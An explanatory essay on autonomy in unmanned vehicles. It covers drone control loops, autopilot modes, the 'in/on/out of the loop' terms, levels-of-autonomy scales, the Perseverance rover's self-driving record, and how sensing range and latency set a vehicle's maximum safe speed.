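# Autonomy in Unmanned Systems: Sensing, Adaptation, Speed and the Limits of Human Oversight

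## What unmanned systems are and where people fit in their control

An unmanned system consists of a vehicle with no person aboard, the station from which people control it, and the communication link between the two. The vehicle may fly, drive, float or dive. Size and endurance vary widely. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009), the US Air Force was then flying both the one-pound BATMAV, which stays up for 45 minutes, and the Global Hawk, which flies at 60,000 feet for some 30 hours. Armies, surveyors, farmers, police forces and delivery firms all use unmanned systems.

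The word "drone" usually means the vehicle alone, which is misleading in a discussion of control because much of the control equipment is on the ground. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) instead defines an unmanned aircraft system as the aircraft plus its "control and monitoring unit", and has a separate term, the C2 link, for the data link through which people manage the flight.

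### The parts and the control cycle

PX4 is an open-source autopilot that runs on aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles, and its *Basic Concepts* guide describes the main parts of a small drone. A small computer called the flight controller reads the sensors and drives the motors. It needs at least a gyroscope for rotation, an accelerometer, a magnetometer for heading and a barometer for height. None of these gives a position on the map, so the automatic modes also need satellite positioning or a substitute. Some vehicles also carry a more general "companion computer" for heavier work such as computer vision. A radio sends data to the control station and receives commands from it.

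Large unmanned aircraft that fly beyond the horizon depend on satellites to communicate with their operators. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in 2009 the Predator and Reaper, the U.S. Air Force's main armed drones, used commercial, unencrypted satellite links, and that much of the control traffic ran on frequencies where it had low priority.

Control of any such vehicle is a repeating cycle. Sensors take measurements, software or a person uses them to estimate where the vehicle is and how it is moving, software or a person decides on a correction, and the motors carry it out.

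Suppose a gust pushes a hovering quadcopter two metres to the east. A pilot flying by hand sees the drift, judges its size and pushes the stick west. An autopilot does the same work through a set of nested controllers, which PX4's *Controller Diagrams* lays out. The outermost one compares positions and asks for a velocity in proportion to the error:

wanted velocity = K × (wanted position − estimated position)

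If K is 1 per second, a two-metre error produces a command to move west at two metres per second, up to a set limit. The next controller compares that command with the estimated velocity and sets an acceleration, which the software converts into thrust and tilt. A third controller turns the error in tilt into a rate of rotation, and the innermost one turns the error in that rate into motor commands. The inner loops have to run fast. In one common open-source autopilot, the attitude loop, which controls tilt and heading, runs about 400 times a second. Every loop depends on the estimate, so if the estimated position is two metres off, the controllers will hold the aircraft steady two metres from its intended position.

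A pilot can hand over these steps one at a time. PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* lists the settings in which that happens.

| Mode | What the autopilot does | What is left to the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acro | Stops the rotation when the pilot releases the sticks | Levelling, height, position, route |
| Stabilized | Also levels the aircraft | Height, position, route |
| Altitude | Also holds height | Stopping sideways drift, route |
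| Position | Also brakes and holds its place against the wind | Route, from moment to moment |
| Mission | Flies a route stored in advance | Planning the route, watching, stepping in |
| Offboard | Follows commands that another computer sends during the flight | Setting the task, watching, stepping in |

In the rows down to Position mode, the vehicle takes over estimating and correcting. In Mission mode it also executes a plan, but a person still writes that plan. The vehicle can choose its own route only in the last row, where a companion computer interprets camera images.

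Moving the inner steps onto the vehicle makes delays in the link much less harmful. When a distant pilot makes every correction, data must come down the link and a command must go back up each time, and a long enough delay makes the vehicle unstable. Once the vehicle closes the fast loops itself, the same delay only limits how quickly a person can assign tasks and check the results. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control.

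### One inspection flown three ways

Take a drone that has to photograph the underside of a road bridge, where a contractor put up scaffolding the night before.

Under remote control, the pilot steers throughout, sees the scaffolding on the video feed and flies around it. In an automatic flight, the drone follows a route that someone stored last week. It holds that route accurately and corrects for wind, but will fly into the scaffolding unless the pilot steps in. In an autonomous flight, the drone detects the scaffolding, plans another path that still covers the bridge, and carries on. Automatic behaviour means fixed responses to inputs that a designer foresaw, without any choice among courses of action. Autonomy is the degree to which a system carries out a given task in an uncertain setting without human input.

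The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, makes a similar distinction between automatic and autonomous drones. According to its Q&A page for drone users, *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?*, the pilot of an automatic drone must take over when something unforeseen happens, while an autonomous drone handles it without the pilot. EASA allows automatic drones in every category of operation but excludes autonomous ones from the "open" category, which covers low-altitude flights of light drones without prior authorisation, because that category provides no way to verify them thoroughly enough.

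The term "autonomous" is also used inconsistently. PX4 classes its Mission mode as "autonomous", though EASA would call it automatic. The European Commission defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, regardless of how capable the drone is. By that definition, even the sophisticated bridge drone is not operating autonomously while its pilot has a working link. The definition seems to cover a simple drone that loses its link and flies home by a stored procedure, but the British regulator, the CAA, excludes such pre-programmed returns in *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*.

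American weapons policy treats human supervision differently. The Pentagon's January 2023 directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises. A supervisor's power to intervene therefore excludes a European civil drone from the autonomous category but does not exclude an American weapon. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The following month, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticized the continuing lack of a settled meaning for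 "autonomous weapons."

Scharre and Horowitz (2015) explain in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* why people misunderstand each other when they discuss autonomy. They separate the relationship between person and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the kind of decision it makes, and argue that these vary independently. A land mine and a toaster are equally simple, and both work without human involvement once activated, but nobody would regulate them the same way. They conclude that calling a machine "autonomous" means nothing until the speaker names the task. The setting matters too, because a drone that reliably avoids scaffolding in daylight may fail to do so in fog. This is one problem with the numbered scales of autonomy that engineers have proposed.

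### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe a person's place in the control cycle, or loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. An operator whose stop command takes effect only after the action has finished is therefore out of the loop, even if their job is to supervise the system.

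Small drones are a simple example of a human on the loop. In older versions of the PX4 autopilot, moving the control sticks takes a multicopter out of an autonomous mode and puts it in Position mode by default, except during a critical-battery emergency. Fixed-wing aircraft ignore the sticks in autonomous flight, so their pilots need another way to intervene.

These positions apply to each function separately, so a single vehicle can involve all three at once. On an armed patrol drone, the stabilising system makes a correction every two or three thousandths of a second, so people are out of the loop for that function, which is uncontroversial. The drone follows a stored route while an operator watches the map and can redirect it, which puts the operator on the loop for navigation. It may also pick out a possible target, but it cannot fire until a person approves, so a person is in the loop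 for that decision.

If the radio link fails, functions that need the operator's approval stop, while those the operator can only veto continue. The system therefore keeps navigating, with the operator now out of the loop instead of on it, but the attack cannot go ahead because no approval can arrive.

Even for a single function, whether a human is in the loop can depend on where one draws the loop's boundary. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The missile calculates its own intercept course with no human in that loop, but a wider loop that includes the pilot's decision to release it at a particular aircraft does have a human in it.

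*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) makes a similar point with adaptive cruise control. The driver is on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front, and in the loop if the process is driving the car. DiNapoli's harder case is the US Air Force's planned drone wingmen, to which the pilot of a crewed aircraft would "call plays". It is unclear whether calling a play puts the pilot in the loop or on it, and DiNapoli notes that former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen counts a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

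DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, concludes that the Pentagon should drop the loop terms altogether. His examples support a narrower conclusion, that the terms fail as labels for whole vehicles or long missions. Most of the confusion goes away once the speaker names the action, such as releasing the missile, steering it or detonating it. But naming the action doesn't address another of his objections, that "in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of the person's involvement. Someone who approves every request without reading it still qualifies. The phrase "meaningful human control" is supposed to fill that gap.

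### From a loop to a straight line

Military planners have their own version of the control cycle, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), usually credited to the US fighter pilot John Boyd. It differs from the engineers' cycle mainly in its second step. The engineers' estimator produces a position and a speed, whereas orienting means interpreting the situation, for instance working out whether the truck ahead carries soldiers or refugees.

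The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047*, published in May 2009, forecasts how computing would change this loop. It assumes that unmanned aircraft are most attractive where the human body limits the mission, for example in speed of reaction. It expects technology to cut the time for a complete loop to "micro or nano-seconds" by 2047. Observing, orienting, deciding and acting would then merge into a "perceive and act" vector, in which action directly follows perception. People would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. The plan's stated reason was competition, since adversaries were seeking automation for their own drones.

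In the near term, the Air Force planned to have one pilot handle several aircraft, which it expected would cut the number of operators needed for transit flights by up to 40%. It planned full autonomy for 2025 to 2047, but only if political and military leaders first settled the legal and ethical questions about machines that make lethal decisions. Commanders would set the level of autonomy by type of mission, and sometimes by mission phase, and people would still be able to override the system "instantaneously".

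That last promise is hard to reconcile with the rest. If a loop takes a microsecond and a person needs even one second to react, the machine completes a million cycles before the person can override it. By then, the person can stop only what follows the decision that caused the alarm. The override also has to travel over a link, and the U.S. Air Force conceded in the same document that no communication system guarantees delivery. The microsecond figure may cover only computation, since a camera also needs time to deliver an image and an aircraft needs time to turn.

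Some readers immediately noticed the change from "in the loop" to "on the loop." *Path to Autonomy* (2009), an August post on the blog Moral Machines, recalled the roboticist Noel Sharkey's warning that the human role in such decisions was becoming vanishingly small, and suggested that "on the loop" reinforced the trend.

Senior officials later adopted the phrase as a goal. According to DiNapoli, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told a Senate committee in 2020 that the armed forces had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to act at "the speed of relevance". In 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. US policy does not require a human in the loop either, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) treats the supposed requirement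 as a myth.

The flight plan leaves three questions open. The first is what drives increases in autonomy. The Air Force credited faster computing, but better sensors, on-board adaptation, jammed links and a shortage of pilots are also possible causes. The second is how much human oversight speed allows, given the seconds between the first sign of trouble and the last moment when a person can still help. The third is what engineers can build into the vehicle and its controls to keep it safe when there is too little time for a person to step in.

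## Does autonomy grow in proportion to sensing and adaptation?

The 2009 flight plan credited faster computing with making unmanned aircraft more autonomous. Another common explanation is that autonomy grows in proportion to how well a vehicle senses its surroundings and adapts to them. Checking this requires measuring autonomy, and engineers have disagreed about how to do that since the 1970s.

### Scales of autonomy

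In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two MIT engineers who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles, listed ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | Deciding and acting |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
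| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepting or ignoring it, and acting |
| 5 | Acts once the person approves | Approving |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | Vetoing |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own rules call for it | Reading whatever arrives |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

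At level 5, the person is in the loop. At level 6, the person is on the loop if the veto period is long enough to use. From level 7 up, the person is out of the loop and learns of the action only afterwards.

The levels are ordered, but the steps between them are not equal. Going from 6 to 7 removes the person's power to prevent the action, while going from 7 to 8 changes only the reporting. Nobody can say that a system at level 8 is twice as autonomous as one at level 4, so "in proportion" can only be meant loosely.

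In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide automation into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A drone looking for a lost hiker might collect images and flag warm shapes without help, wait for a person to choose which one to inspect, and then fly there by itself. Its level of automation would be high for three of the functions and low for choosing an action.

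The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) went back to a single scale with four levels. At level 1, "human operated", a person makes every decision. At level 2, "human delegated", the vehicle runs functions such as engine control once a person has switched them on. At level 3, "human supervised", the vehicle can start many activities by itself, within the tasks a person has set. At level 4, "fully autonomous", it receives goals, turns them into tasks and carries them out alone. A person can still step in during an emergency, but possibly after a long delay, so level 4 covers systems whether or not anyone could stop them in time.

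The US standards institute, NIST, took a different approach in a series of workshops that began in 2003. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) rates a system on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people. A robot mower on a fenced lawn scores high on independence and low on the other two. The group renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

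### The case against a single number

In 2012 a task force advising the US defense secretary recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, pointed out that one vehicle can be at several levels at once, just as the armed patrol drone has people in, on and out of the loop for different functions. The mix also changes between take-off, search and landing.

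The Board also argued that the Pentagon had misread Sheridan. He had offered a way to describe who does what at a given moment, but program managers treated his levels as a sequence of development goals. They set milestones for the computer's functions when they should have asked which combination of people and software did the job best. According to the Board, this produced brittle designs that needed extra staff whenever conditions changed. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning also criticize levels, arguing that models of this kind may not describe how operators of complex systems behave.

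The Board proposed dropping levels and examining, for every design, which people in the chain of command the software helps, in which phase of the mission it helps them, and what it makes worse elsewhere. For example, a planner tuned to expected conditions gives more precise results in those conditions but is more likely to fail in others.

This is a convincing case against rating whole vehicles, but the Board's own definition is too broad. It counts any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, so it doesn't distinguish a drone that follows a stored route from one that plans a new route around scaffolding. The Board also insisted that no fully autonomous systems exist, since people supervise all of them to some degree. That is true if supervision includes setting goals and limits beforehand, but it doesn't show that anyone can stop the system once it is running.

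### The argument for proportionality

In its roadmap, the Department of Defense treated the ability to understand and adapt to the environment as a requirement for high autonomy. The proportionality claim is stronger, because it makes sensing and adaptation determine how much autonomy a system has. The argument has three steps:

1. People have to help an unmanned system because it cannot perceive its surroundings, or adjust to them, well enough.
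2. Better sensors and better on-board adaptation supply the missing perception and adjustment.
3. The need for human input therefore falls as sensing and adaptation improve.

Some early evidence seems to support a proportional relationship. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) plotted well-known military vehicles, including the Predator and the Global Hawk, by the complexity of the mission and roughly the share of it that the system handled without a person's direct involvement. More complex missions involved more uncertainty and demanded more adaptability. Several of the vehicles fell close to a straight line.

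The Council's committee, which had estimated the positions itself, attributed the line to design habit rather than a law of nature. Developers had given more autonomy to vehicles with harder missions without considering other combinations. Two reference points lay far off the line. A thermostat is 100% autonomous at a trivial task, and a crewed fighter performs very complex missions with little autonomy. The Army's ten-level scale for its Future Combat Systems program, which the Council reprinted, likewise paired each step toward independence with a step in perception, from basic driving sensors at level 1 to data from every participating unit at level 10, so autonomy measured on that scale will rise with sensing.

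The need for autonomy may also lead to better sensing. The Council noted that high autonomy requires more sensing and processing. A navy that needs a vehicle to work alone will buy it good sensors, so autonomy and sensing will increase together even if the sensors did not cause the autonomy.

The first step of the argument leaves out much of what people contribute. The Council sorted human work in these missions into control and authorization, coordination, and intelligence. Perception belongs almost entirely to the intelligence group, along with planning and diagnosing faults. Authorizing an activity and issuing orders are different kinds of work from perception. A camera that identified every truck correctly would not give anyone the authority to attack one, nor would it determine who is responsible for a mistake. Judgement is a harder case because software can do some of it, such as weighing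 fuel against distance. But whether a target is worth the risk to people nearby depends on the commander's aims and the law, which sensors cannot detect.

The second step equates sensor data with understanding. Schaffner (2016), in *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems*, proposed judging surveillance operations by their "understanding-to-data ratio", meaning how far the data go toward answering the operation's question. A missile-defence radar collects little data, but the question is narrow and a few returns are enough to show whether something is coming in, so engineers can automate the response. A drone filming a town collects perhaps 30 frames a second for a question as open as "what is going on here?" A better camera makes automation harder unless the understanding improves too.

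Schaffner also thought that only people could interpret such video as it arrived, but *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes software that recognises soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live feeds. His distinction still holds, though, because a system can label every vehicle in a town without determining what they are doing there.

Even where perception is the bottleneck, the need for human help depends on the setting as well as the machine. Sensors that are more than sufficient over open water may be inadequate under trees. The need may also fall in jumps as sensing improves. Someone has to watch a drone constantly if it misses one obstacle in ten, and probably also if it misses one in a hundred. The watcher can leave only once failures are rare or harmless enough for the owner to accept. A tenfold improvement in sensing may therefore save no labour, and a small further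 improvement may save most of it.

### Landmines and Reapers

A system can operate without human input even if it has little ability to sense or adapt. A landmine, for example, needs no human input after someone has laid it, and its only sensor can be a simple pressure switch.

A defender of the claim can fairly reply that a mine is merely automatic. But if only systems that sense their surroundings and choose a response count as autonomous, then autonomy rises with sensing by definition, and the claim no longer predicts how much people will be involved. The mine's task also needs careful wording. A mine can explode under a weight but cannot explode only under an enemy soldier, and it acts alone despite that limitation.

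The Reaper is the opposite case. Its sensors can follow a single vehicle for hours, but in 2011 it needed many people. According to the Department of Defense, the US Air Force needed 1,750 pilots, or about 27 per patrol, to keep up 65 round-the-clock patrols flown mainly by its Reapers and the older Predators. *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (Grabowski and Rajkowski, 2013) reported that a single Predator took four operators on constant watch.

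Better sensors were one reason for the large staff on the ground, because people had to process the data. Grabowski and Rajkowski cite a Defense Science Board estimate that about a third of the people supporting Air Force drones did this work.

Another reason, the Board found, was that the armed forces were not taking full advantage of proven automation such as automatic take-off and landing, route following and automatic return after a lost link. American designers had largely kept the jobs of a crewed aircraft and had people do them remotely over a radio link. The number of pilots in 2011 is therefore a poor guide to what the aircraft could have done alone with the technology already available.

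### The Perseverance rover

NASA's Mars rovers come closest to a fair test of the proportionality claim, because the task and the planet stay roughly the same while the equipment improves. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can drive a rover there in real time (Oitzman, 2021, *NASA Mars Perseverance completes first Autonav drive*).

The delay alone does not make a rover autonomous in the sense of choosing its own path. Planners on Earth can study images, work out a safe route and send it for the rover to follow exactly, or they can send only a destination and let the rover find its way around the rocks. No one on Earth steers the rover in real time in either case, but only the second method needs on-board vision good enough to detect hazards.

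Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, has a dedicated co-processor for images. Its software uses pairs of pictures to measure distances and map the terrain. It also compares successive pictures to measure how far the rover has moved, since wheels slip. According to ScienceAlert, Perseverance can do this while driving, whereas Curiosity, which landed in 2012, and the older Opportunity had to stop, take pictures and process them before going on.

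Perseverance used self-driving far more than earlier rovers did. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (*Science Robotics*, 2023) reports that self-driving software evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km the rover covered in its first Martian year. The previous self-driving record for any rover was 2.4 km, which Opportunity accumulated over 14 years, or about 5% of its lifetime distance. Nobody seems to have published a comparable share for Curiosity, but it had driven roughly 24 km by the time Perseverance landed. Since it had not beaten Opportunity's record, its share was at most about a tenth.

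*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance had driven 42.3 km by December 2025, over 90% of it autonomously. In the paper's breakdown by driving mode, the rover steered around obstacles by itself for 75% of the distance and followed paths sent from Earth for 23%. The higher figure may include stretches where the software mapped the terrain without choosing the path. The 75% figure is therefore a better measure of how far the rover drove on paths it chose itself, and it is still far above what any earlier rover achieved.

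Perseverance overtook Curiosity's total distance in May 2025, having taken about a third of the time. Maimone and colleagues credit both faster image processing and a mission plan that allows long drives between sampling sites. IFLScience's *Perseverance Just Completed A Marathon On Mars* quotes Maimone as saying that the science team chooses how the rover spends its time, so distance also depends on scientific priorities. The comparison therefore overstates what vision alone achieved, though a different mission plan seems unlikely to account for most of a jump from a tenth or less to three quarters.

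People still plan the rover's drives, even when it steers itself. Perseverance crossed a boulder field half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time that earlier rovers would have needed, but planners still mapped the general route, according to *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*, from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover. On its record day in June 2025, the rover drove 411.7 metres, steering itself for 98% of the distance. The team on Earth had timed the start for when the motors would be warm enough and allowed for the tilt of the ground to keep the Sun out of the cameras. Parasuraman and colleagues argued in 2000 that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them.

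The same rover, with the same cameras, also needed much more help on one short stretch. In late 2024 it crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that its motion-measuring software often had nothing to track from one picture to the next. The software failed 34 times there, which was 42% of all such failures in the mission up to December 2025, and the failures cut short two days' drives. Before the third drive, engineers on Earth switched off the usual protection against repeated failures and had the rover confirm its movement only once every 20 metres. The engineers accepted this risk because the ground was firm and the rover could free itself even after 20 metres of spinning its wheels.

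NASA has since automated more of the work. A rover's estimate of its position gets worse as it drives, which limits how far it can safely go on one plan. In February 2026 Perseverance finished a 159-metre drive, then corrected its own position estimate by taking five pairs of pictures and matching them to a map made from orbit. Maimone and colleagues expect this to allow kilometre-long drives on a single plan. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the use of AI to plan a route, which is normally a job for people on Earth.

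The Mars record supports a limited version of the claim that autonomy grows in proportion to sensing and adaptation. For one task in one kind of setting, with the communication delay unchanged, better on-board vision greatly increased how much the machine did by itself. The landmine and the Reaper show that the relationship does not hold when the task, the rules or the reasons for human involvement differ.

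### Capable, permitted and forced

A system's autonomy can mean what it is able to do alone, what people allow it to do alone, or what circumstances force it to do alone. Much of the confusion over autonomy comes from failing to distinguish these meanings.

Engineers can test what a system is capable of in a given task and setting, but people such as regulators, commanders and owners decide what it is permitted to do. The EU excludes autonomous drones from its "open" category, even a drone that could inspect a bridge safely by itself. Wood and colleagues observe that people can rarely judge whether using a military system is permissible from the system alone, and that the context and the limits placed on its use usually matter more. Permission can also exceed capability. A mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, yet armies laid mines for generations before the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibited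 anti-personnel mines for its member states.

Unmanned systems have to act autonomously when no person can reach them or respond in time, whether because of distance on Mars or water in the sea. The National Research Council found that undersea vehicles had more on-board autonomy than aircraft partly because they had to operate without communication with an operator. In war, jamming also forces autonomy, as does a barrage of incoming missiles that leaves no time for a person to approve each interception.

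The scales don't correspond partly because they measure different things. The Army's ten levels mostly rank capability. The Department of Defense's levels 2 and 3 depend on what a person has delegated or permitted. The developers of the X-45, an experimental American combat drone, defined their third level partly by circumstance, with the system acting when there is too little time for the operator to respond.

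Sensing and adaptation contribute directly only to capability. They can help a system gain permission to act autonomously if tests convince the people who decide. They do not reduce the communication delay that forces a vehicle on Mars to act without waiting for a human. They may even increase forced autonomy, because a vehicle that perceives and reacts faster can also travel faster, which leaves a supervisor less time to step in.

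A system is dangerous when it has to act alone in a situation it cannot handle. If the Perseverance rover loses track of its movement, it can safely stop and wait for instructions from Earth. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its sensors and software must keep up with its speed.

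## How on-board sensing sets the speed of safe action

A vehicle's maximum safe speed depends on how far ahead its sensors can reliably detect an obstacle, how long the system takes to turn sensor data into a command, and how hard the vehicle can brake or turn. The vehicle also needs to estimate its position and speed. Outdoors, a satellite receiver usually supplies the position, but the signals are too weak to be much use indoors or under a bridge, and an opponent can jam or imitate them.

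### Finding a position without satellites

The gyroscope and accelerometer in a flight controller together make up an inertial measurement unit. Software adds up the measured rotations to get the vehicle's orientation, adds up the accelerations to get its speed, and adds up the speeds to get its position. This works in darkness and smoke and needs no outside signal, but the errors add up too. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, then after time t

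position error = ½ × b × t²

A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimated position half a metre off after 10 seconds, 18 metres off after a minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten minutes. Errors in orientation have a larger effect. If the estimated tilt is wrong by one degree, the software counts part of gravity as a sideways acceleration of 0.17 m/s², and the position is almost nine metres off after 10 seconds. A small drone with cheap inertial sensors can rely on them alone for only a few seconds.

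Visual-inertial odometry adds a camera. The software finds distinctive points in one picture, locates them in the next, and uses their shifts to work out how the camera moved. A single camera cannot measure the size of that movement, because a short move past a nearby object looks the same as a long move past a distant one. The accelerometer, or a second camera a known distance from the first, supplies this scale. With the camera added, errors grow mainly with the distance travelled. If the estimate drifts by 1% of that distance, a one-kilometre flight ends with the drone ten metres from its estimated position, while the estimate for a hovering drone hardly drifts. The method needs visible texture, which is why the Perseverance rover's motion tracking failed so often on featureless ground, and it works less well when fast movement blurs the pictures.

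Neither method can remove drift once it has built up, because each estimate starts from the previous one. Matching camera images to a stored map can remove it, as Perseverance did using a map made from orbit. Each match is independent of the one before, so errors do not accumulate. The errors are usually small, but occasionally they are very large, because two fields or rows of houses can look alike, and snow or a harvest can change the ground after the map is made.

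Most systems therefore combine the methods, usually with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weights each source by its estimated uncertainty. Inertial sensors track motion during the milliseconds between pictures, odometry tracks it between map matches, and the map matches correct the drift.

### Detecting what is in the way

Even a vehicle with centimetre-accurate positioning can hit a crane that is not on its map. To detect objects, most small drones use cameras and a neural network trained on labelled examples. The detector's range depends on how many pixels an object spans in the image, and that number is inversely proportional to distance.

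*Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) calculates the reaction time available to a camera system that detects other aircraft. The system's network could track an object with 95% probability once the object spanned about 14 pixels. With the system's cameras, that gave a maximum range of 163 times the object's diagonal as seen from the front, or 287 metres for a large six-rotor drone and 525 metres for a bigger winged one. In a head-on encounter, the system had 14.35 seconds to react to the six-rotor drone and 13.12 seconds for the winged one. The winged drone left less time despite its longer detection range because the closing speed was 40 metres per second instead of 20.

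*RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2026) compares other sensors, which have different weaknesses. Cameras do badly in poor light, smoke and reflections. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, works in the dark and produces a detailed picture, but it takes more computing power and still struggles in dense smoke. Radar works through smoke and dust and measures an object's speed directly, whereas a camera or lidar has to compare several readings. But radar's picture is sparse and noisy, which makes it hard to tell how large an object is. In the paper's tests with thrown balls, the mean radar position error reached 0.93 metres in one direction.

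Every detector can miss a real object or report one that isn't there, and reducing one error usually increases the other. The range that matters for safety is therefore the distance at which the detector finds nearly every relevant object. A camera that can detect a house at 200 metres may not detect a power line until the line is ten metres away.

### The stopping distance

A picture is out of date by the time a system has processed it. *Towards Streaming Perception* gives the example of a car that moves between the moment the camera records it and the moment the algorithm finishes. The delay between an event and a usable estimate of it is the perception latency. The total latency also includes the time taken to choose a response, send the command and start the manoeuvre.

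Suppose a drone is flying at speed v when an obstacle comes within sensing range. During the total latency t, nothing changes and the drone covers a distance v·t. It then brakes at a constant rate a. Its speed falls to zero in a time v/a, and its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). To stop before reaching the obstacle, it needs a sensing range R of at least

R = v·t + v²/(2a)

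Solving for the speed gives the fastest at which the drone can still stop:

v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − a·t

Take a braking rate of 10 m/s², roughly the acceleration of gravity. A quadcopter can produce that by leaning back 45 degrees and increasing its thrust by about 40% to hold its height. The top safe speeds, in metres per second, are then:

| Reliable sensing range | Latency 0.1 s | Latency 0.5 s | Latency 1 s |
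| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m | 9.0 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| 10 m | 13.2 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| 20 m | 19.0 | 15.6 | 12.4 |
| 40 m | 27.3 | 23.7 | 20.0 |

The table shows how much more slowly a drone must fly when a remote person decides when to brake. If the round trip over the link and the person's reaction together take one second, a drone with a 10-metre sensing range can safely fly at up to 7.3 metres per second, compared with 13.2 for an on-board system with a latency of 0.1 seconds. To fly at the higher speed with the remote person in charge of braking, the drone would need a sensing range of about 22 metres. Delay reduces the safe speed by a larger proportion when the sensing range is short, so it matters most among trees and buildings.

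Cutting latency below 0.1 seconds adds little speed. With no delay, the drone in the 10-metre row could fly at 14.1 metres per second, up from 13.2. Doubling the sensing range to 20 metres, with the delay still at 0.1 seconds, raises the limit to 19.0 metres per second.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the obstacle stands still, that full braking begins at once and that the drone stops exactly at the obstacle. Position errors reduce the limit further. In *Localization matters too*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) include them with perception range and latency among the factors that determine a drone's maximum safe speed. In the simplest case, the designer subtracts the possible error from the range. Subtracting two metres from a 10-metre range lowers the limit from 13.2 to 11.7 metres per second.

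### Dodging and event cameras

Drones can also swerve. Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, analysed a robot that wants to reach its destination as soon as possible and so keeps its forward speed, avoiding stationary obstacles only by moving sideways. To move sideways by a distance s and come to rest there, it accelerates for half the distance and brakes for the other half, which takes 2√(s/a) in total. It has to finish before it reaches the obstacle, so

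v = R / (t + 2√(s/a))

The safe speed for dodging rises in direct proportion to range, while the safe speed for braking rises roughly with the square root. With a latency of 0.1 seconds, a sideways move of 0.8 metres and an acceleration of 10 m/s², braking allows the higher speed at ranges below about seven metres, and dodging does beyond that. Dodging also requires free space to one side, which a corridor may not have.

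Mandaokar and Rinner put the latencies of three kinds of camera from the 2019 analysis into this formula, with a sensing range of two metres and the same sideways move and acceleration. An ordinary camera with a 26-millisecond delay allowed a speed of 3.38 metres per second, a stereo pair with a 17-millisecond delay 3.43, and an event camera with a 7-millisecond delay 3.49.

Each pixel in an event camera independently signals changes in brightness within microseconds and with very little blur, instead of the camera taking pictures at fixed intervals. Falanga, Kleber and Scaramuzza (2020), in *Dynamic obstacle avoidance for quadrotors with event cameras*, argued that existing drones, which took tens of milliseconds to react, were too slow for fast flight among moving objects. Their quadcopter used the timing of the signals to separate moving objects from the static background. The whole process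 took 3.5 milliseconds, and the drone avoided objects approaching at up to 10 metres per second, indoors and outdoors.

The drones' agility explains most of the apparent contradiction between that experiment and the tiny differences in the two-metre calculation. The drone in the calculation accelerates gently and takes 0.57 seconds to move aside, so saving 19 milliseconds on sensing makes little difference. If it could accelerate at 200 m/s², which only an extremely agile machine can do, the same formula would give 13.1 metres per second with the ordinary camera and 15.0 with the event camera. Low latency is most useful to a vehicle that is already very agile, and then mainly against objects that appear at close range.

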